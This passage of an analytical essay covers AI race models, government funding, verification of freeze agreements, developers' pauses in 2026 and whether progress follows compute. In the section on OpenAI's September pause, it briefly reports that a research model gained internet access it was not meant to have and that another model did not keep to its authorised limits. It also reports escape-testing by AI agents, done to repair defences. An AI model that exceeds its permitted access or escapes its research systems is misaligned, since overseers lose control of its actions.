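The model also gives an exact condition for when competitors keep going against their shared interest. Gan adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe to get a cumulative hazard, then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce it to be worthwhile. For the three companies acting together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A company acting alone needs a reduction of 8.3 points, because it bears only a third of the danger its speed adds and risks losing the prize by slowing down. If a month's delay would cut the hazard by an amount between those two figures, all three would prefer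 a slower pace, but none would slow down alone.

One company's restraint also achieves little. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the three companies would choose to spend half their compute on research, so the model can't show that real companies would race this hard. The share of the added danger that comes from the contest depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the share is 65 percent when that chance is 75 percent and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

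For the question of who pays, the larger gap is that computing power in Gan's model grows by itself and customer revenue doesn't affect companies' decisions. The equations can still give a rough estimate of what would happen if funding dried up. If compute stopped growing at the start of the takeoff and companies still used half of it for research, the takeoff would last about 32 months instead of 18. If they also stopped serving customers and used that compute for research, it would last about 23 months.

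In this model, losing every source of new chips would delay general AI by about a year. But that result assumes that AI has already automated much of AI research and that the software feedback loop is strong. Somebody must pay to reach that point, and then pay for electricity and staff after the customers have gone.

### What governments have paid for

Governments could in principle fill that role, and the United States has tried something like it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, attributes the programme partly to fear that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed to meet its goals.

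More recently, the US government has done more to encourage private spending than to replace it. The AI Now Institute calls the government a "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, citing investment, executive orders and a reluctance to regulate. Stargate, the data-centre project that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, relied on private investors. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than Alphabet now invests in two days.

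In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach general AI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The recommendation shows that some people in government want general AI for strategic reasons, but the commission can't appropriate money. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 doesn't settle whether the government would pay for it either, since the accord deals with safety controls and audits.

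China's published plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching general AI first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China has also put large sums into the supply chain, including a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) set up in 2024. The fund would help a push for general AI, but China would want its own chips anyway.

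Some evidence supports the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI. The statement is ambiguous, because the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI in a loose sense that would include any capable chatbot. Companies' ambitions are easier to document. Alibaba's chief executive, for instance, said in 2025 that general AI was the company's primary goal.

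These plans suggest that Beijing prioritised applications in 2025, while companies such as Alibaba pursued general AI partly on their own initiative. Published plans can't rule out a secret programme, or a change of priorities once a rival seems close to general AI. American strategic demand may depend more on Washington's beliefs about Beijing's intentions than on the intentions themselves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes fewer safety precautions because it minds losing, whether or not its rival is trying as hard to win.

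### How much a government could replace

The Apollo programme gives a rough idea of what a rich country will spend on a technological race. It cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, and all of NASA cost about 0.7 percent. The table applies those shares, and the 1 percent that Carey assumed as a ceiling, to a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. It compares the results with the about $760 billion that the five largest American technology firms were expected to invest in 2026.

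| Size of programme | Share of GDP | Yearly budget today | Share of the five firms' investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at its peak | 0.4% | $130 billion | 17% |
| All of NASA at its peak | 0.7% | $220 billion | 29% |
| Carey's ceiling | 1% | $320 billion | 42% |

An Apollo-sized programme could therefore replace about a sixth of present spending. A Chinese programme taking the same share of GDP would spend about $80 billion a year. Neither would sustain the current boom, but the comparison slightly understates what a government could do, because much of the firms' money pays for serving customers, and a government racing for general AI could avoid most of that spending.

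A single project looks more affordable on an Apollo-level budget of $130 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so the budget would buy three a year, each about as large as the biggest sites operating in late 2026. One year's budget would also nearly cover the $140 billion training system that Nesov projected for 2028. But the $770 billion system he projected for 2030 would take six years of such budgets, and Congress began cutting Apollo's funding before the first Moon landing.

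A determined government could thus keep one leading project going at today's scale if private funders withdrew, and could probably pay for one more large increase. To maintain the current growth rate after that, it would have to spend a share of GDP that the United States has spent on wars but not on peacetime research.

### The objection that inevitability is a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute disputes the idea that somebody will build general AI regardless. It argues that companies promote this belief because it brings in investment. The claim that general AI is always about to arrive, and that a rival will build it if one company doesn't, gives investors a reason to keep paying and governments an excuse not to intervene. The institute thinks that people who warn of catastrophe also help the companies, by making AI seem more powerful than it is and by encouraging the idea of an arms race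 with China.

The companies plainly benefit from this belief, which is a reason to discount what they say about it, but not to think they're insincere. Meta's finance chief warned internally about the cost of failure and Zuckerberg went ahead anyway, which looks more like conviction than a line for investors.

The critique is more persuasive as an account of how a race starts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that don't mind who wins take every precaution, and in Gan's model, companies slow down drastically when speed no longer affects the prize. Both races depend on what the competitors believe about winning. If executives and officials came to doubt that the first general AI would bring a lasting advantage, much of the strategic demand would disappear even if money were plentiful.

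The AI Now Institute also questions whether scaling up current approaches can produce general AI. It cites a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought this was unlikely. Models have improved a great deal since then, and some of those researchers may have changed their minds. But if the majority was right, founders who believe in general AI and governments that fear their rivals could not achieve it just by buying more chips.

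## The view that general AI could be given up by choice

People who think general AI could be given up by choice mostly accept that it would be profitable, at least for its sellers. They think developers, voters or governments might still hold it back because they fear what it would do. This differs from the view that buyers will prefer cheaper specialised systems, because it involves people giving up something they could have had.

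### Grace's case for slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts addresses people who fear that AI will cause human extinction but have dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Her idea of slowing down includes cutting funding for AI in general, moving effort from riskier to safer work, or halting one kind of work until researchers are confident it is safe. She argues that the economic pressure to build a valuable technology is weaker than people suppose, and her examples of restraint include human cloning and nuclear power.

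She also thinks coordination doesn't require a world government. Hardly anyone eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because each person has their own reason not to. If developers came to believe that a machine would probably kill them too, most would have a similar reason not to build it. Stigma could discourage others, and countries might pass similar laws without negotiating, since every government should fear losing power to a system it can't control.

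Grace uses a simple game to explain why racing may be a mistake. Two players each have property worth 10 units, and building AI costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. If the world survives and only one player built, that player takes the other's property. Each player does best by matching the other. If the rival holds back, building means an expected loss of 1 unit, but if the rival builds, building too reduces the expected loss from 10 units to 6.

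With those payoffs, mutual restraint is stable only if the chance of disaster is above 45 percent. Below that, each player does better by building, no matter what the other does. This is a problem for Grace's argument, because the AI researchers in a survey she cites gave a median estimate of only 5 to 10 percent. But she made up the payoffs, and extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, restraint would be stable above about 8 percent. So two players who agreed on the chance of disaster could still disagree about whether to race, if they differed on how bad it would be.

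Grace thinks a delay of even a year or two could be valuable, because safety researchers would have more time, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also takes seriously the objection that safety research may be more useful on more advanced systems, in which case developers who can delay only for a limited time should do so later. Another objection is that faster progress now might be smoother, giving people less of a shock. She doesn't settle these questions, but she tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI are worthwhile.

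### Whether narrow AI is a good enough substitute

Giving up general AI would be easier if people could get most of its benefits another way. Karl von Wendt's essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* proposes shifting to powerful narrow systems, at least until someone can prove that a general system would be safe. He expects narrow AI to provide self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. His main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

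Von Wendt thinks narrow systems would be easier to control. A program like AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no reason to seek power or protect itself, and people still decide which problems it works on. He concedes that a superintelligent system could do things that no collection of narrow ones could, and that building many separate systems might cost more. Narrow AI could also help someone make weapons, and several narrow systems working together might become as hard to control as a general one.

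His argument works best when developers know in advance what they want, such as a protein's shape. It is weaker for open-ended research, where general models have recently done very well. The newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Results like this suggest that people would lose more by giving up further progress. They don't rule out a compromise in which people keep using today's general models but build no stronger ones.

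The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also calls for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence, and for building something else instead.

### How much risk the benefits would justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when faster economic growth would be worth a chance of extinction. In his simplest model, a society decides how many years to run advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of ending the world. Another year is worth the risk as long as

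*g* ÷ *δ* is at least *v*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the average American today, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and a typical person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, *v* rises. They have more to lose if they die, and each extra dollar adds less to their well-being.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The society should then keep using AI until *v* reaches 10 ÷ 1 = 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the formulas below, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

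In the first case, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount:

1. The value of a year of life is *v* = 6 + ln *c*.
2. It reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, which means people consume 55 times as much as today.
3. At 10 percent growth, this takes 40 years.
4. The chance of surviving 40 years at 1 percent risk a year is about 67 percent.

The society would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

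In the second case, well-being has a ceiling. Its formula is 7 − 1/*c*, so the average American already has 6 of the 7 units that money could ever provide:

1. The value of a year of life is *v* = 7*c* − 1.
2. It reaches 10 when *c* = 11/7, which means people consume 57 percent more than today.
3. This takes about 4.5 years.
4. The chance of extinction over that time is about 4 percent.

If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, *g* ÷ *δ* would be 5. That is below today's value of 6, so the society should never start, whichever formula is right.

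Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt AI. These are the largest chances of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| What AI brings if people survive | Well-being close to logarithmic | Well-being with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7% |
| 10 percent growth, and half the yearly death rate | 57% | 29% |

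If well-being has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a lot, because the extra years offset those that people might lose to extinction. Von Wendt's claim about medicine is therefore especially important. If narrow AI could halve the death rate by itself, general AI would mainly offer extra consumption, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards 5 percent.

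The choice would also depend on income. With the second formula and 10 percent growth, an average American should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7 percent. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 percent. A worldwide agreement to stop might therefore be much more attractive in rich countries than in poor ones, even if everybody agreed on the danger.

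Jones's model describes what would be best for a whole society, so it can't be used to predict what a company would do. A company earns revenue from AI immediately, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are neither its owners nor its customers. The model also leaves out safety research, which could make waiting worthwhile. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to pauses. Its original results contained a coding error, but his corrected code, from August 2025, shows that pausing for some time is the best choice under some assumptions.

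### Why agreements to hold back get harder to verify

A government might be willing to stop only if it knew that its rivals had stopped too. Gan, whose race model left out governments, takes up this problem in a second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In it, two countries agree to freeze the capability of their AI, but each can cheat by continuing in secret. One country is six months behind the other.

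The freeze stops research into stronger AI but doesn't stop the countries from adding chips. As in Gan's race model, computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating in the second year can progress much faster than one that starts on the first day. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because it gets 81 percent of its progress from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it closes the gap. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months, although neither country's AI has improved.

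The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. Less time means it needs more monitoring. Gan calculates how much the two countries would be willing to pay for it, using invented values:

1. Each country gets 2.5 units if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race openly, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully.
2. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the open race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0.
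3. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
4. The agreement is worth 1.5 units more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months since the freeze began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
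| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would pay enough to keep the other from cheating. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because keeping it would be safer and therefore worth more.

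Agreement is harder between closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to work at the original monitoring price. Gan compares his result with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years. On his main assumptions, monitoring would have to become much cheaper for the plan to last that long.

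Gan chose the national values and monitoring costs for illustration, so the exact dates matter less than the reason the time runs out. His standard for deterrence is also low, because a country that cheated with a 32 percent chance of getting caught would still succeed about two times out of three. A government that couldn't tolerate those odds would need far more monitoring.

Gan treats the growth in computing power as fixed, but countries could change it. If an agreement also limited new chips, or investors stopped paying for them, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink. A shortage of money could therefore make it easier for countries to keep a freeze they had chosen for other reasons.

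### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suggests that even a company worried about catastrophe will not promise to stop while a rival is close behind.

Developers first paused significant work that summer. After a security incident involving its own AI agents in July, OpenAI suspended any work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its post *Path to Astra* says it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, so the pause can't have kept customers waiting long. In a 31 August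 post on its security efforts, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared AI development in August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The closest things to one were a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release and a proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to set testing standards.

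"Pacing the frontier" became the usual name for such ideas and the title of an open letter. On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise requires a company to train its models more slowly. Musk also endorsed the essay. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, but said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

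Some people doubted the companies' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that experts had doubts and that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". China's reaction is a bad sign for the kind of agreement Gan describes, because both countries would have to believe that an agreement was worth more than racing.

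President Trump also refused to slow the industry. By mid-September he had rejected new guardrails, writing that AI needed only a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Federal limits on the pace of AI were unlikely without his support, so any slowdown would depend mainly on the companies.

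### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown methods. Training resumed on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI now barred internet access during such training.

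OpenAI itself judged the repairs good enough. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The 11-day pause therefore shows that a company will stop to repair a specific fault, but it is weaker evidence that a company will wait until outsiders are satisfied.

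The direct cost of the pause is hard to estimate. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian business report, cites a forecast that OpenAI would spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, or about $1.4 billion every 11 days. This shows why a company in OpenAI's position would want to resume quickly, but it doesn't measure the cost of the pause, since most of the spending would have happened anyway.

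In late September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up any sales from that model but kept the product line. According to thezvi, it had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, by late November, less than two months after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

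### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei wrote in a second essay that Anthropic would postpone the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was the longest announced that year. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that no safety incident had caused it. Amodei wanted a higher standard of safety before the next generation of models, and he said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

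This is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading developer will delay its main work by choice, but the developer may be giving up little. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time. If AI capability doubles every four months, a complete stop of six weeks would delay progress by about a third of a doubling. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion from its stock-market listing 11 days earlier.

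The delay might even help Anthropic's profits in the short run. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went to serving paying users, according to Világgazdaság. The other 73 percent, which paid for training, research and free users among other things, comes to about $1.5 billion every six weeks. Anthropic won't save all of that, because it still has to pay for chips it has already committed to, but it can use some of those chips to serve customers.

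Amodei also argued that voluntary measures weren't enough and that federal law should set the rules. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, government agencies or licensed auditors to test the models, and a regulator to have the power to ban a release. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. thezvi reported that OpenAI had recently suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies could compare perplexity figures more easily than general promises of caution, but they would still have to trust or check their rivals' figures.

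Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing about ten AI lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. By the end of November 2026, several of the most important leaders had publicly supported slower progress. OpenAI's pauses had lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic planned to restart in January. Her guess could still be right, but agreement among leaders has so far produced only short delays.

The table lists the conditions under which developers would probably continue, slow down or stop. The evidence for stopping is the weakest because it comes from models, not from anything a leading developer has done.

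| Condition | Likely response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is close behind, and no law applies to both | Continue | Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026. |
| Expected revenue can't cover the next round of spending | Slow | Amodei limits Anthropic's orders for computing to avoid bankruptcy. |
| A developer finds a security fault it can repair | Pause for days or weeks, then continue | OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August and for 11 days in September. |
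| A finished model fails internal safety tests | Withhold that model and release a later one | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and had released Astra 6.2 by late November. |
| A developer wants better safeguards and can afford to wait | Delay the next model | Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, soon after raising $81.3 billion. |
| One law slows every domestic developer | Slow together | Amodei has asked for such a law, but Trump opposes slowing the industry. |
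| Rival countries can verify a freeze cheaply | Stop for a limited time | In Gan's main example, an agreement lasts 18.9 months. |
| Developers believe that general AI would probably kill them too | Stop, even without a treaty | Grace's game supports this in theory, but no leading developer has stopped for this reason. |

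## Does capability follow the calendar or the resources spent?

A pause, a new law or a shortage of money would each slow the growth of computing power. How much this would slow capability depends on where progress comes from. If capability follows the calendar, good ideas arrive at about the same rate whatever developers spend, so a smaller budget makes little difference. If it follows the resources spent, progress slows when spending does, and somebody has to keep paying to sustain it. A software feedback loop might reduce this dependence on spending, because AI systems could then replace new chips as the main source of progress.

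### A model in which compute sets the pace

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model in which progress follows resources. Its variables are:

- Y, the time horizon at 50 percent success, in minutes
- C, the compute a developer spends on training, in FLOP
- E, the compute it spends on experiments, also in FLOP
- A, the quality of its algorithms, as a multiplier on training compute
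- t, calendar time in years

If A doubles, a training run achieves what would previously have taken twice the compute. The product A × C is therefore effective compute, and the first equation makes the time horizon depend on it alone:

Y = F(A × C),

where F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β and λ are positive numbers. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. In this equation, ideas don't arrive just because time passes. If E stays fixed, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

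The result follows in four steps, with growth measured in doublings per year:

1. Growth in the time horizon equals s × (growth in C + growth in A). The number s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiments outpace algorithms, that ratio rises and algorithms speed up until they catch up. Their growth settles at (λ ÷ β) × growth in E.
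3. Suppose developers always divide compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as total research compute, so growth in the time horizon equals s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute.
4. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so s must have been constant too. Growth in the time horizon is therefore a fixed multiple of growth in compute.

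Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. These values make the multiple about 0.89, which fits the nearly equal growth in OpenAI's compute and time horizon.

Suppose compute growth slows from fourfold a year to twofold, or from two doublings a year to one. The time horizon would also double half as often, every fourteen months instead of every seven. Over two years it would grow about 3.3-fold instead of nearly 11-fold. If budgets froze and only better chips kept compute growing, at 1.49 times a year, the time horizon would double about every two years.

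The main model leaves out researchers, but a variant includes them as a second input. In that variant, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while growth in compute halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50, with a doubling time of just under 13 months. Hiring more researchers would therefore make up for little of the missing compute.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

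Whitfill and colleagues built their model from the historical trends, so they couldn't also use those trends to test it. They tested it instead on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A is roughly fixed within a family, and differences in time horizon should come from training compute. Their model predicts that time horizon plotted against compute will form a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families.

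The analysis used 30 data points covering a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. It fitted one slope to all of them but allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the largest model too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating how much compute each result would have taken with the best balance of text and model size, which raised the R² to 0.949. With s at 0.45, ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 if methods stay the same.

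The fit is good, but two model families are a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues estimated Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks, and tested Llama directly but less carefully than METR usually does. Some flattening remained after the adjustment. If it reflects a real decline in what extra compute achieves, a slowdown in spending would slow progress more than the main model predicts.

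The larger gap is that the test covers only the first equation. It holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether new methods come from experiments or simply from the passage of time. The calendar view and the resource view disagree mainly on this point.

### What slower spending would do to the forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues then put OpenAI's own spending projections from September 2025 into the model. Those projections had compute growing at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that, in line with the limits on money and lead time that other forecasters expect. The resulting delays, compared with simply extending the trend, are:

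| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent success | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar pattern in the forecasts of some people inside AI companies, who thought general AI would arrive either during the rapid build-up of chips or much later.

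OpenAI has since made larger plans, including the 10-gigawatt campus it leased in August 2026. The older projections already assumed fast growth until 2028, so the new plans mainly affect the years after that. If the slow growth rate is half the fast one, each extra year of fast growth achieves as much as two years of slow growth and brings later milestones forward by a year. If OpenAI kept compute on its old trend through 2029, the four-year delay for one-month tasks would disappear. A single burst of construction followed by flat budgets would only postpone the slowdown.

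Recent progress has also been faster than the model predicts. The time horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven. At that pace, it would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month of about 160 hours around May 2027. For compute alone to explain the change, its growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to about 11-fold, and it has not risen by anything like that much.

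Reasoning models may explain part of the difference. On three measures of capability, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning within the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects.

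### How fast methods improve, and the case of GPT-5

Whitfill and colleagues rearranged their model to estimate that better methods multiply the effect of compute by 3.5 a year. They started with growth in the time horizon, subtracted the part that training compute explains, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, so the close match with a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues may be partly luck.

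A more direct method is to set a fixed target and measure how much faster developers reach it each year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure is narrow because it covers only how well a model predicts text and leaves out post-training.

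These gains took thousands of hours of human work, by one very uncertain estimate. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, 82 improvements brought a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each 1 percent of speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full speedup took about 5,600 hours. Six AI models were each given up to $10,000 to improve a late version of the program, but they made only small contributions.

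Developers spent more on experiments in each year for which algorithmic progress is quoted, so the yearly rate could reflect rising spending rather than the passage of time. If experiments caused the gains, the rate would fall once spending stopped growing.

Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 stayed on the upward trend in time horizon. This doesn't show that capability follows the calendar, because the final training run is only a small part of the resources that go into a new model. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and in one of their calculations Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of research compute. OpenAI could therefore have used less compute to train GPT-5 but more to find out how to train it.

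GPT-5 is a counterexample to the simplest resource view, that a better model always needs a bigger training run. It fits the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which better algorithms (A) can make up for less training compute (C). It would also fit if methods improved steadily with time, regardless of the resources spent.

### When a software feedback loop would sustain itself

Whitfill and colleagues leave out any software feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, let AI systems do research too. They ask when this would lead to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone keeps speeding up progress while compute, staff and other outside inputs stay fixed.

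Suppose algorithms get 1 percent better. This affects how fast researchers find the next improvements in two ways:

- Directly, past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find.
- Indirectly, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The strength of this path is the product of its two links.

Progress accelerates if the two effects together raise the speed of discovery by more than 1 percent, stays exponential if they raise it by exactly 1 percent, and gradually dies out if they raise it by less. In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.4 percent, AI becomes 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability adds 0.8 percent to research output. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 percent, so progress would gradually die out. If each 1 percent of capability added 1.4 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 percent, and progress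 would accelerate.

The main model by Whitfill and colleagues has no indirect path, and its direct effect is always below 1 percent, so progress has to slow once compute stops growing.

Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since the launch of coding agents has been 9 percent. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so at 9 percent per point AI would multiply research productivity by about 3.3 over a year, less than the factor of about 7.1 that the loop needs. They stress that the data are poor and that their estimate of the gain per point has been rising.

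Even full automation of AI research might not start the loop, because ideas could get harder to find or compute for experiments could run short. The loop might also improve only narrow abilities, such as optimising training programs, without making AI much better at work that customers pay for. Faster research would then bring in little extra money.

In a METR note (2026), two of the economists, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write that the weakest part of the calculation is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which is poorly known. They doubt that any known bottleneck is certain to stop an acceleration, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

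In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of about 1.7. He points to the short tasks that AI manages inside OpenAI and to diminishing returns. Each gain in capability should speed research up by less than the one before, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* explains.

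Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went in a few years from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems. He argues that persistent work can uncover many easy gains people have missed. The comparison is plausible, but checking a proof usually takes far fewer resources than testing a new way to train a large model.

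### What Anthropic's data show

Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI research and development its own systems completed with people supervising only the general direction. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

A rise of that size would make research about 1.35 times as fast, not 26 times, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The whole would then take 74 percent of the old time.

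Anthropic's August report was consistent with a modest effect, putting the acceleration of progress at less than a factor of two (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought AI was a key factor in sustaining it. Its safety policy defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly accounting for a substantial part of it.

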